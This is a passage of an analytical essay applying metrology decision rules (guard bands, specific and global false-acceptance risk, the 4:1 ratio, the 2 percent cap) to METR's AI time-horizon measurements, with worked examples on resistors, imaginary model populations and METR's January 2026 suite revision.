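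A few dozen longer tasks, of 32 hours each, would be enough to tell these cases apart, because the three curves predict success rates of 29, 44 and 63 percent at that length.

The same shortage explains the long upper tail of METR's interval. Some bootstrap resamples contain hardly any of the longest tasks. If METR drew tasks independently, about one resample in eight would have two or fewer tasks of 16 hours or more among its 228 draws. Those resamples have little data to pull the curve down at the long end, so the fitted time horizon can be enormous. Cotra attributed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to near-saturation of the suite and said that it was hard to distinguish levels of capability in that range.

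Failures on longer tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon, as happened with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, the model succeeded at almost 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. Yet METR estimated its time horizon at 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours. If the suite had stopped at two hours, the estimate would have been longer.

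### How longer tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5

When METR first published its interval for Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it did not believe the upper end of 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite had too few long tasks to rule out a high value, but after using the model and seeing its other results, METR would have been surprised by a time horizon above 20 hours.

The larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes, but the upper end of the interval fell from 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours) to 729 minutes (about 12 hours). The upper end therefore went from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

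METR switched to different testing software at the same time, so the software might have been responsible. But METR also ran the old tasks on the new software, and the interval was still 106 to 1,258 minutes. The new tasks therefore made the difference. (These figures predate the correction of March 2026.)

At a 16-hour limit, the longer tasks change Opus 4.5's result from inconclusive to a firm pass. The specific risk of passing it, calculated from the upper half of each interval, falls from 5.6 to 0.4 percent, even though the estimate moves closer to the limit.

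METR was right to doubt the old upper end, but a tester applying a decision rule would have had to state that doubt as prior knowledge and combine it with the measurement rather than ignore the upper end.

### Ten imaginary benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* deals with missing long tasks by making assumptions about them. It covers tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that models usually produce before they answer. These time horizons are much shorter than METR's and come from a different suite, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

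The suite had 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. On the 31 benchmarks that need only a short answer, the fitted curve gave a time horizon of 150 minutes. The 95 percent interval had a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound.

The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, and the interval shrank to between 8 minutes and an hour. If the limit on this kind of time horizon were one hour, Astra would go from failing to passing under simple acceptance, even though it had attempted no new tasks.

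Some evidence suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Astra did poorly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, and would presumably do worse on longer ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated about 30 minutes using mathematics alone. But a reader objected in the comments that nobody had shown Astra would score zero on new tasks of more than two hours. Based on the existing results, the reader thought it might succeed at about half of the tasks lasting two to four hours.

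The objection is especially strong against the narrow interval. An interval should shrink because the tester has learned something, but this one shrank because of ten assumed scores. Its upper end was still 219 hours with only one imaginary benchmark and about five hours with three. The researchers call their figures rough, put the true value between 8 minutes and an hour, and say a reliable measurement will need longer tasks.

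### What laboratories do outside an instrument's range

A laboratory calibrates an instrument by comparing it with reference standards at several points. The stated uncertainty applies only over the range those points cover. If a sample reads higher than the strongest reference solution, a chemist usually dilutes it by a known factor, measures it again and multiplies the result by that factor. If an object is too heavy for one balance, a technician uses a larger one. When neither option is available, the laboratory can report that the value is above the top of the range, without giving a best estimate.

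METR's "at least 16 hours" is a report of this last kind. It can still support a verdict if the limit is far enough below the top of the range. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is the estimate divided by 1.88, so with the same relative uncertainty, a firm fail requires a reading of at least 1.88 times the limit. If only readings up to 16 hours are reliable, the suite can support a firm fail only for limits up to about 8.5 hours. A firm fail at a 24-hour limit would require a reading of about 45 hours.

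The upper end of the newer interval for Opus 4.5 is about 12 hours, so the suite can show that the model meets a 24-hour limit. A regulator using this suite with that limit could clear weaker models but could not prove that a strong one exceeded it.

Evaluators can't dilute an AI model to half its capability, so they need longer tasks or a different kind of test. METR (2026) used a different kind of test for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result. That judgment rested mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and information from Anthropic. Such a comparison can rank two models, but it can't show whether either exceeds a 24-hour limit.

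### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended the range with much longer tasks, known as TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

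If a work week means 40 hours, Astra would fail a 24-hour limit under simple acceptance. If its relative uncertainty matched Mythos Preview's, the lower end of its interval would be about 21 hours. The fail would then be firm for a 16-hour limit but not for a 24-hour limit, where the probability that Astra conforms would be about 6 percent.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Raising the top of a task suite's range from 16 to 40 hours therefore keeps the suite useful for less than five extra months, and writing new tasks can take longer than that. METR and the research group Epoch AI developed a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and a METR researcher said models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

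Timing people on such tasks is also slow and expensive, since one attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled professional a week. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates as well.

The extra tasks should narrow METR's interval more than they reduce the real uncertainty, because the bootstrap treats estimated times as exact. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

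### Tasks that have no scale in hours

In the title of the November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure." Task length is only part of the difficulty. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

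Faisal writes that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar." These grades show progress, but they are not in hours, and there are few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

A suite's measuring range therefore depends on the kind of task as well as its length. The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about real work. As Faisal reports, Naam found 80 percent time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or about 5 and 11 hours. Some of the gap may come from differences in how METR and the companies define and time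 a task. But for a regulation meant to limit what AI can do in everyday company work, even a four-hour reading on METR's suite could be outside the range where the suite is informative.

### Putting the range into the decision rule

A decision rule for time horizons should specify the lengths and kinds of task for which the suite is reliable, and how to treat a model that is beyond them. For METR's January 2026 suite, the rule might fail a model if the limit is eight hours or less and the model's whole interval is above it. If the limit is 16 or 24 hours, the rule might clear a model whose whole interval is below it and treat any other result as inconclusive.

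Someone then has to decide whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. If it counts as a pass, Mythos Preview meets a 24-hour limit because METR had too few tasks that it might fail. Developers would also have no reason to help pay for longer tasks, since a better suite could only hurt them. Counting it as a fail gives them a reason, but makes them bear the whole burden of a poor suite. At the current rate of growth in time horizons, every leading model would soon be beyond the measuring range and would therefore fail, so a 24-hour limit would work like a much lower one.

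A provisional fail is probably the best choice for a limit meant to trigger safeguards. The safeguards would apply until METR, or another tester named in the rule, had tested the model on longer tasks, and the rule would set a deadline for that test. Any harm from a false rejection would then be temporary. A provisional fail would be a poor choice if even a few months of safeguards did more harm than a false acceptance.

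The measuring range, like the guard band, has to be set before the test. METR posted its 16-hour notice on the day it published the result for Mythos Preview. That timing was reasonable for a research chart but would not be for a regulation. The rule could instead base the top of the range on how many longer tasks the suite contains and how many of those have measured human times. It also needs a date for rechecking the range, since METR introduced the suite in January 2026 and was warning about its upper end by May.

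## False acceptance in a production run of resistors

Each case so far concerns a single diode or a single AI model. A factory that tests thousands of items also needs to know how many wrong verdicts to expect overall. OIML works this out for a supplier of wire-wound precision resistors, whose resistance must be between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms (Ω).

The supplier first measures a sample of resistors with an ohmmeter so accurate that its uncertainty is negligible. The results follow a normal curve centered on 1,500 Ω with a standard deviation of 0.12 Ω, so about 90 percent of the resistors conform. Shipping the other 10 percent would cost too much, and so would a more consistent machine. The supplier therefore decides to test every resistor and remove the bad ones.

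The ohmmeter on the production line is fast but less accurate. Its standard uncertainty is 0.04 Ω, so its expanded uncertainty U is 0.08 Ω. The supplier accepts readings from 1,499.82 to 1,500.18 Ω, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 Ω, a quarter of U, at each end.

Of every 100 resistors the machine makes, 90 are good and 10 are bad. On average, 83 of the good ones pass and 7 fail, while 9 of the bad ones fail and 1 passes. Customers receive 84 resistors, about 99 percent of which are good. But the supplier throws away 16, and 44 percent of those were good.

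The global consumer's risk is the probability that a resistor picked at random from production will be bad and pass, which here is 1 percent. The global producer's risk is the probability that it will be good and fail, here 7 percent. Each risk is named after the party it usually harms, either the customer who relies on a bad resistor or the producer who can't sell a good one.

### Calculating the two risks

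Let x be a resistor's true resistance and m its reading. The calculation uses two curves. The production curve, g(x), describes how common each true resistance is among the resistors the machine makes. The measurement curve, f(m | x), describes how likely each reading is when the true resistance is x. In this example, g is centered on 1,500 Ω with a standard deviation of 0.12 Ω, and f is centered on x with a standard deviation of 0.04 Ω.

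The product g(x) f(m | x) gives the probability density for a resistor that has true resistance x and also reads m. Each global risk adds up this product over the combinations that lead to one kind of error:

R_C = ∫(x outside the limits) ∫(m accepted) g(x) f(m | x) dm dx

R_P = ∫(x within the limits) ∫(m rejected) g(x) f(m | x) dm dx

R_C is the global consumer's risk and R_P is the global producer's risk. The inner integral is over the readings and the outer one is over the true values. For a resistor whose true value is 1,500.21 Ω, the inner integral in R_C is the chance that it measures 1,500.18 Ω or less, which is Φ(−0.75), or 23 percent. For one at 1,500.25 Ω, the chance is 4 percent. The outer integral weights these chances by how often the machine makes such resistors. A computer has to evaluate the integrals numerically.

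Both formulas count errors as a share of all the resistors made, but some sources count them as a share of the accepted resistors. ILAC defines global risk as the average probability that an accepted item is bad, which for the resistors is 1 in 84, or 1.2 percent. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010) calls this the conditional false accept risk. It notes that "false accept risk" in most of the literature means the unconditional kind, partly because nobody had developed the conditional one until the late 1970s. Customers receive only the accepted resistors, so the conditional figure is closer to what they want to know.

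The denominators are easy to mix up. In another example from OIML, a manufacturer of ball bearings wants no more than 0.1 percent of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection, and accepts a producer's risk of 7.5 percent in return. The text describes this risk as 75 good bearings in every 1,000 that fail inspection, but the formula gives 75 in every 1,000 made. Only about 116 of those 1,000 would fail, so almost two thirds of the rejects would be good.

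### Moving the acceptance limits

The table shows the results of the two integrals for the resistors with guard bands of different widths. The third row gives OIML's example to one more digit, and the other rows use the same method.

| Guard band at each end | Readings accepted | Bad resistors passed, per 1,000 made | Good resistors failed, per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,500 ± 0.12 Ω | 0.5 | 248 |
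| 0.5U | 1,500 ± 0.16 Ω | 4 | 115 |
| 0.25U | 1,500 ± 0.18 Ω | 10 | 69 |
| None | 1,500 ± 0.20 Ω | 19 | 37 |
| −0.5U (guarded rejection) | 1,500 ± 0.24 Ω | 45 | 7 |

Each step up the table prevents some false acceptances but rejects more good resistors for each one prevented. Adding the supplier's guard band of 0.25U rejects about 3.5 good resistors for each bad one it catches. Widening the band from 0.25U to 0.5U rejects about 8 more good resistors for each additional bad one caught, and widening it from 0.5U to U rejects about 35. If shipping a bad resistor did ten times as much damage as scrapping a good one, the supplier should accept readings up to about 1,500.17 Ω.

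A more consistent machine would reduce both errors. OIML gives figures for a process with a standard deviation of one sixth of the permitted range's width, or 0.067 Ω for these resistors. Even with a slightly worse ohmmeter (a standard uncertainty of 0.05 Ω) and no guard band, the consumer's risk would be about 0.1 percent and the producer's risk about 1.5 percent. Very few resistors would be near a limit, so measurement errors would rarely change whether a resistor is accepted.

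### Using production data to judge one resistor

Suppose a resistor reads 1,500.15 Ω and the supplier wants to be 95 percent sure that each resistor it passes conforms. From the reading alone, the conformance probability is Φ(0.05/0.04), or 89 percent, so the supplier rejects it.

But the supplier also knows that the machine makes many more resistors near 1,500.1 Ω than near 1,500.2 Ω, so the true value is more likely to be below the reading than above it. When both curves are normal, Bayes' theorem combines the two pieces of information in a weighted average:

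y = (y₀/u₀² + m/u²)/(1/u₀² + 1/u²)

Here y is the combined estimate, y₀ the production mean, u₀ the production standard deviation, m the reading and u its standard uncertainty. Each weight is a precision, which is one divided by a squared standard uncertainty. The standard uncertainty of the combined estimate is 1/√(1/u₀² + 1/u²), which is smaller than both u₀ and u.

The production mean gets a weight of 1/0.12², or 69, and the reading gets 1/0.04², or 625. The reading therefore has 90 percent of the total weight, and the combined estimate is 0.1 × 1,500 + 0.9 × 1,500.15 = 1,500.135 Ω. Its standard uncertainty is 0.038 Ω. The conformance probability rises to Φ(0.065/0.038), or 96 percent, and the resistor passes.

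The production data can also mislead if the machine has drifted. If its resistors now averaged 1,500.1 Ω, the correct conformance probability would be 93 percent and the resistor should fail. The share of bad resistors would have risen from 10 to 21 percent, and the global consumer's risk with the supplier's original guard band from 1.0 to 1.7 percent. OIML therefore assumes a stable process, which a manufacturer can check by measuring samples from time to time. It also warns that describing a process reliably usually takes a large sample.

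### Shared risk, specific risk and global risk

Despite its name, "shared risk" is a decision rule, also called simple acceptance. Specific and global risk are two ways of counting the errors that any decision rule produces. Specific risk counts them for one item with a known reading, and global risk averages them over the population.

Under simple acceptance, the global consumer's risk for the resistors is 1.9 percent, but if a resistor reads 1,500.2 Ω, the reading alone gives a 50 percent chance that it is bad. ILAC also notes that an instrument can meet a 2 percent global criterion while its specific risk is close to 50 percent. The gap is smaller under guarded acceptance. With the supplier's guard band, the global risk is 1 percent, but a resistor that only just passes has a specific risk of 31 percent.

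Both figures can be right because only about one resistor in a hundred reads between 1,500.19 and 1,500.20 Ω. The many resistors near the middle of the range are almost certainly good, and they bring the average down.

Production data would lower the specific risk at 1,500.2 Ω from 50 to 30 percent, but a better ohmmeter would raise it again. With a standard uncertainty of 0.01 Ω, the specific risk at the limit would be 44 percent, because the reading would outweigh almost everything the supplier knew about the machine. The global risk under simple acceptance would fall, however, to 0.6 percent, because fewer resistors would be borderline.

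### The 4-to-1 ratio and the 2 percent cap

To limit wrong verdicts, calibration laboratories in the United States long required an instrument's tolerance to be at least four times the uncertainty of the calibration. Morehouse's *NCSLI 2024 Decision Rules* (2024), a set of training slides, traces this 4:1 ratio to Hayes and Crandon of the US Navy in the mid-1950s. According to Song, in *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*, the military standard MIL-STD-45662A adopted the ratio in 1988 and the national standard ANSI/NCSL Z540-1 did so in 1994.

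A later American standard, ANSI/NCSL Z540.3 (2006), limits the risk itself. When a laboratory verifies that an instrument is within its tolerances, it must keep the probability of false acceptance at or below 2 percent and document it. Somppi, who works for the instrument maker Fluke, quotes this clause and advises on how to apply it. The standard still allows the old ratio when estimating the risk isn't practical. Morehouse's *TUR is not enough* (2021) adds that laboratories are expected to have evidence that it isn't.

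Z540.3 defines the ratio as the full width of the tolerance divided by 2U. For the resistors, the ratio is 0.4/0.16, or 2.5, so the supplier's ohmmeter would not qualify unless its standard uncertainty were 0.025 Ω or less.

In its handbook, NASA calls the ratio a crude tool that doesn't hold the risk to any particular level. The ratio dates from a time when laboratories couldn't calculate risks cheaply, and NASA finds it hard to understand why anyone still uses it. It ignores the share of items that are good before the test, which is often the largest influence on the risk. With a ratio of 4 and no guard band, the global consumer's risk is 1.3 percent if 90 percent of the resistors are good, but 2.2 percent if only 70 percent are. If all of them are good, the risk is zero whatever the ratio. The ratio also doesn't apply to an item with a single limit, such as the Zener diode.

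Laboratories can calculate the 2 percent in the cap in different ways. Under simple acceptance, the bad resistors that pass are 1.9 percent of all those made but 2.1 percent of those accepted, so the rule meets the cap only if the laboratory counts them as a share of all resistors made. Keysight, another instrument maker, applies the cap to any test point labeled "Pass." According to Quality Magazine, the handbook that accompanies the standard includes one method based on specific risk and another based on global risk.

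The choice between them makes a large difference to the supplier:

| What the 2% cap applies to | Highest reading accepted | Good resistors failed, as a share of all made |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all resistors made | 1,500.20 Ω | 4% |
| Each accepted resistor, using its reading and production data | 1,500.136 Ω | 19% |
| Each accepted resistor, using its reading alone | 1,500.118 Ω | 26% |

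As a shortcut, Somppi recommends that most calibration laboratories accept errors of up to √(L² − U²), where L is the tolerance on each side of the target value. For the resistors this limit is √(0.2² − 0.08²), or 0.183 Ω, which gives a global consumer's risk of about 1.1 percent. The formula needs no production data, so a laboratory can use it for an instrument it has never tested. But the formula limits only the average risk. A resistor that reads 1,500.183 Ω has a specific risk of about a third, judged by the reading alone.

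### A single buyer and an average risk

Metrologists disagree about whether someone who buys one resistor or sends in one instrument for calibration should accept a risk stated as an average. ILAC reports the view that a laboratory with no history for an instrument or its model can only state specific risks. Keysight points out that data on similar devices may be hard to get and may not represent the device being tested. Morehouse's *A Simplification of the Differences Between Specific and Global Risk* suggests that a customer with a critical application might choose specific risk.

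*Global and Specific Risk*, by forcemeasurementguru, uses a football comparison to argue for looking at the single result. A kicker who makes 97 percent of his field goals from the 35-yard line can still miss one, and after a miss his average is no guide to whether that kick went in. The comparison goes too far, because nobody can see a resistor's true resistance the way spectators can see where the ball went. The average therefore remains useful evidence even after the measurement.

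A buyer who knows only that a resistor passed and was picked at random from the accepted ones has a 1.2 percent chance of having a bad one. Buying one resistor instead of a thousand doesn't change that probability. A buyer who also sees the reading should use it, because under the supplier's rule and given the production data, the chance that a resistor is bad is almost zero at a reading of 1,500.05 Ω but 16 percent at 1,500.18 Ω.

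The average must also come from the right population. Suppose a laboratory uses simple acceptance and tests equal numbers of resistors from this machine and from the more consistent one. About 1 percent of the resistors would be bad but pass, and almost all of those would come from the worse machine, so that machine's customers would face nearly twice the stated risk.

The best argument for a global criterion is that the alternative rejects so many good resistors. If every accepted resistor must have a specific risk of at most 2 percent, judged by its reading alone, the good resistors rejected make up about a quarter of production. A company that owns hundreds of instruments may reasonably prefer accepting a few bad ones to rejecting so many good ones. It may also have the data needed to apply a global criterion. ILAC describes customers who record how often each model passes calibration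 and adjust the time between calibrations to keep that rate high. Such a customer can ask the laboratory to use global risk.

The weighted-average formula uses both the average and the reading, so the laboratory doesn't have to choose between them. NASA prefers this Bayesian method when the laboratory knows how often similar items conform, partly because it helps a technician decide on the spot whether to adjust the instrument. The method also suits a single buyer, provided the buyer's item comes from the population in the data. When the laboratory knows nothing about that population, NASA recommends relying on the reading and its uncertainty rather than the 4-to-1 ratio.

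## False acceptance among AI models tested on one task suite

The resistor supplier knows that some bad resistors will pass and keeps them to about 1 percent of output. A regulator that tested every new AI model could set a similar target for the average rate of false acceptance across those models. The supplier's figure holds because the machine's output stays much the same from week to week and the errors on different resistors are largely independent, but both conditions are doubtful for AI models.

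### A hundred imaginary models

An imaginary population of models can illustrate an average rate of false acceptance. Their true time horizons have a median of 4 hours, and the natural logarithms of those horizons are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0. About two thirds of the models therefore have true horizons between 1 hour 28 minutes and 10 hours 52 minutes. The limit is 8 hours, and each measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.4 on the log scale, close to the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Neither METR nor the metrology bodies have made these calculations.

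The logarithm of the limit is 0.69 above that of the median, so 24 of every 100 models are over the limit. Applying the integrals from the resistor case to log-horizons instead of ohms gives the global risks under simple acceptance. Of the 24 models over the limit, 4 pass, and of the 76 under it, 6 fail, so the regulator gets about 10 verdicts in 100 wrong. Of the models it passes, 5.5 percent are over the limit.

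For a model that measures exactly 8 hours, the chance of being over the limit is much higher than that average. It is 50 percent based on the measurement alone, and 40 percent if the regulator also uses what it knows about the population of models. The average is lower because only about 6 models in 100 measure within 10 percent of the limit.

As with the resistors, a target for the average risk rejects fewer items that meet the limit than a target for each item's risk. American calibration laboratories cap false acceptances at 2 percent of all items tested. To meet that cap, the regulator would need an acceptance limit of about 6.5 hours and would wrongly fail about 10 percent of all models tested. Holding the specific risk to 5 percent for every model, judged by its reading alone, would require an acceptance limit of 4 hours 9 minutes. False acceptances would fall to 0.2 percent, but the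 regulator would wrongly fail a quarter of all models tested.

These rates depend heavily on how many models are near the limit, as OIML points out for production processes in general. If the median were 8 hours instead of 4 and the measurements were just as accurate, simple acceptance would wrongly pass 6 percent of models and wrongly fail another 6 percent. If the models were also more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, each rate would be about 11 percent, so more than one verdict in five would be wrong.

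This kind of crowding is plausible because developers compete to match each other's best models, and a developer that knew the limit might aim just below it.

### Last year's population

Unlike the output of a stable production process, the time horizons of the leading AI models are changing quickly. They were doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026, according to the report that Faisal cites. The table shows what would happen to the imaginary population if all its time horizons grew at that rate while the limit stayed at 8 hours.

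| Time since the population was measured | Median true time horizon | Over the limit, per 100 tested | Wrongly passed, per 100 tested | Wrongly failed, per 100 tested | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h | 24 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.5% |
| 3.6 months | 8 h | 50 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 12% |
| 7.2 months | 16 h | 76 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 22% |
| 1 year | 40 h | 95 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 38% |

After a year, the regulator wrongly passes fewer models than at the start, because few models are still near the limit. A cap on wrong passes as a share of all models tested would therefore be easier to meet, even though 38 percent of the models that pass are over the limit and go without safeguards. A regulator that wanted an average target should apply it to the models that pass.

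Outdated population data also distorts the assessment of a single model. If a model's measured time horizon is 6 hours, its conformance probability is 76 percent based on the measurement alone. Combining the measurement with the original population gives 82 percent, but using the population a year later would give 53 percent. Population data helps the resistor supplier, but here ignoring it would be safer than using year-old figures.

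Time horizons across the whole population probably wouldn't rise as fast as those of the leading models, since developers also release small, cheap models. But the leaders' progress is hard to predict too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. By November, the leading models were reportedly finishing about a week's work on the longer tasks added by Kinniment and colleagues.

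It is also unclear which models belong in the population. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. When it last updated the list in May, it had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The spread of time horizons on the list may be quite different from the spread among the models a regulator would test.

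A legal duty to test every model would solve that problem, but tiny models could then make the rate of false acceptance misleadingly low. If developers submitted 100 of them along with the original 100, the rate would fall from about 4 to about 2 percent, even though the verdicts on the original models would stay the same.

The regulator also could not easily check whether it was meeting its target. Manufacturers traditionally estimated global risk by remeasuring accepted items with a much more accurate instrument and counting the false acceptances, but no such instrument exists for time horizons. There are also few models to count. With 20 models a year, the regulator in the first example would expect 0.8 false acceptances. Even if the errors were independent, it would have a 43 percent chance of making none in a given year and a 20 percent chance of making two or more.

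### METR's January 2026 revision

When METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it measured 14 models again. This is the closest thing to a reproducibility test for time horizons, because it shows how much the estimates move when the same models are tested on a changed set of tasks. For seven of the models, METR listed the old intervals beside the new estimates.

| Model | Old estimate and 95% interval, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change | Within old interval? |
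|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | −35% | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | −57% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | +7% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | +18% | Yes |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | +29% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | +55% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | +11% | Yes |

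The estimates for the other seven models all fell. To the nearest minute, GPT-4 Turbo went from 7 to 3, Claude 3 Opus from 6 to 4, GPT-4o from 9 to 6, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 19 to 11 and from 30 to 20, o1-preview from 22 to 19, and o1 from 41 to 38. GPT-4o's new estimate is within its old interval of 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, so seven of the eight models with a listed interval stayed within their old intervals. For all 14 models, METR says only that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals.

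The seven-out-of-eight result came from a lenient test. The intervals are supposed to cover a switch to an entirely new set of tasks. If the two suites had been independent and equally precise, a new estimate would have landed within the old interval about 83 percent of the time, since both estimates contain errors. But METR removed only 15 tasks and added 73, so 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were also in the old one, and METR had left about 100 of those unchanged. With that much overlap, the estimates should have agreed more closely than independent ones would.

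Time horizons fell for all nine models whose old time horizons were under 45 minutes and rose for all five whose old time horizons were over 55 minutes. If each model's time horizon had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean split between weak and strong models would have been less than 1 in 500.

This can change a model's verdict. With a hypothetical limit of 5 minutes and simple acceptance, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and both versions of GPT-4 in the table would have gone from failing to passing. With a hypothetical limit of 100 minutes, Claude Opus 4 and o3 would have gone from passing to failing. At each limit, none of the 14 models would have switched in the opposite direction.

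The new testing software does not explain the pattern. On the old tasks, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had shorter time horizons with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had longer ones. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

Some of the movement may not be error. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the enlarged suite measures a slightly different quantity. That is a fair defense of the estimates as research, but it would not help a regulator whose limit was still written as "100 minutes," because the same models would have crossed the limit for a reason unrelated to what they could do.

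### Errors that models share

The estimates share errors because every model attempts the same tasks. In the better-fitting of the two statistical models that Nguyen and Fithian built, each task has a single difficulty that applies to all AIs. If a task is unusually easy for its length, or its recorded human time is too long, solving it raises any AI's estimated time horizon too much. Models of similar strength share the most error because their time horizons depend on many of the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and that the suite then had only 14 tasks in that range.

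Models can also share errors in the analysis, such as the modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. The choice of which people to time could matter even more. If all the time horizons in the first example came out too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the regulator would wrongly fail about 31 percent of all models tested.

Factory measurements also share errors. The uncertainty that OIML assigns to the supplier's ohmmeter includes calibration uncertainty, and a calibration error would affect every resistor measured until the next calibration. But the supplier can check the ohmmeter against a more accurate one and correct the error.

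The effect on the regulator depends on how much of the error is shared. For each model, the standard uncertainty u combines a part that all models on the suite have in common and a part that is the model's own:

u² = u_shared² + u_own²

METR (2026) gives a rough indication of how the error divides into a shared part and each model's own part, saying that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because performance is correlated. A shared part of 0.30 and an own part of 0.26 would fit that description. They combine to 0.4, so the uncertainty for any one model is the same as in the first example, but the verdicts now depend on the direction of the suite's error. The middle rows of the table show shared errors of one standard deviation in each direction.

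| Shared error of the suite | Over the limit but passed, per 100 tested | Under the limit but failed, per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Time horizons 26% too short | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Time horizons 35% too long | 0.5 | 11.3 |
| Average over many suites | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The last row matches the first example, so the regulator's average is correct over many suites. But the regulator has only one suite at a time, perhaps replaced every year or so, and about one suite in three would be off by at least as much as the middle rows assume. With a suite that makes time horizons 26 percent too short, more than nine in ten of the wrong verdicts are false acceptances. The only sign the regulator would see is a pass rate slightly higher than it expected.

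Testing more models on the same suite doesn't reduce the shared uncertainty. The standard uncertainty of the average error over n models is √(u_shared² + u_own²/n). For 100 models it would be 0.04 if the errors were independent, but with this split it is 0.30, the same as the shared part alone.

METR's published intervals don't show how much of the error the models share, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A tester could estimate this from METR's public data by redrawing the tasks once, refitting every model to the same draw, and counting how many cross the limit. Repeating this thousands of times would show how often verdicts change together. This method would capture shared error from the choice of tasks, but not from the human completion times.

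A regulator could also set its guard band for a bad suite instead of an average one. To keep false acceptances to 2 percent of all models even when the suite makes measured time horizons 26 percent too short, it would have to lower the acceptance limit from about 6.5 hours to about 5.5. On average, false rejections would rise from about 10 to about 15 percent of all models tested, still much less than the quarter that would wrongly fail with a 5 percent ceiling on each model's specific risk. But the regulator would have to guess the size of the shared error.

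### Comparing models on the same suite

If a suite makes all time horizons too long by the same factor, that error cancels in the ratio between two models' time horizons, and only the models' own errors remain. With the split above, the standard uncertainty of the logarithm of that ratio is 0.26 × √2, or 0.37, compared with 0.57 if all the errors were independent. The 95 percent interval for the ratio then extends a factor of about 2.1 in each direction, instead of 3.0. This is nearly enough to separate a model from one with half its time horizon, but METR is right that there is little point in arguing over whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

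The January revision supports this. The seven models in the table of revised estimates rank in the same order on both suites. Among all 14 models, only the four weakest changed places, and their new time horizons were all about 4 minutes or less.

Comparisons between very different models are less reliable because the models' time horizons depend on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 34 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 89 times as long on the new one. On the new suite, estimates fell for weak models and rose for strong ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. The trend is more sensitive to which tasks are in the suite than to a constant error in human times, which would barely affect it.

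Some errors also affect only certain models. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on METR's old software than on the new. On the original tasks, o3's time horizon was 1.7 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the old software but 1.3 times with the new.

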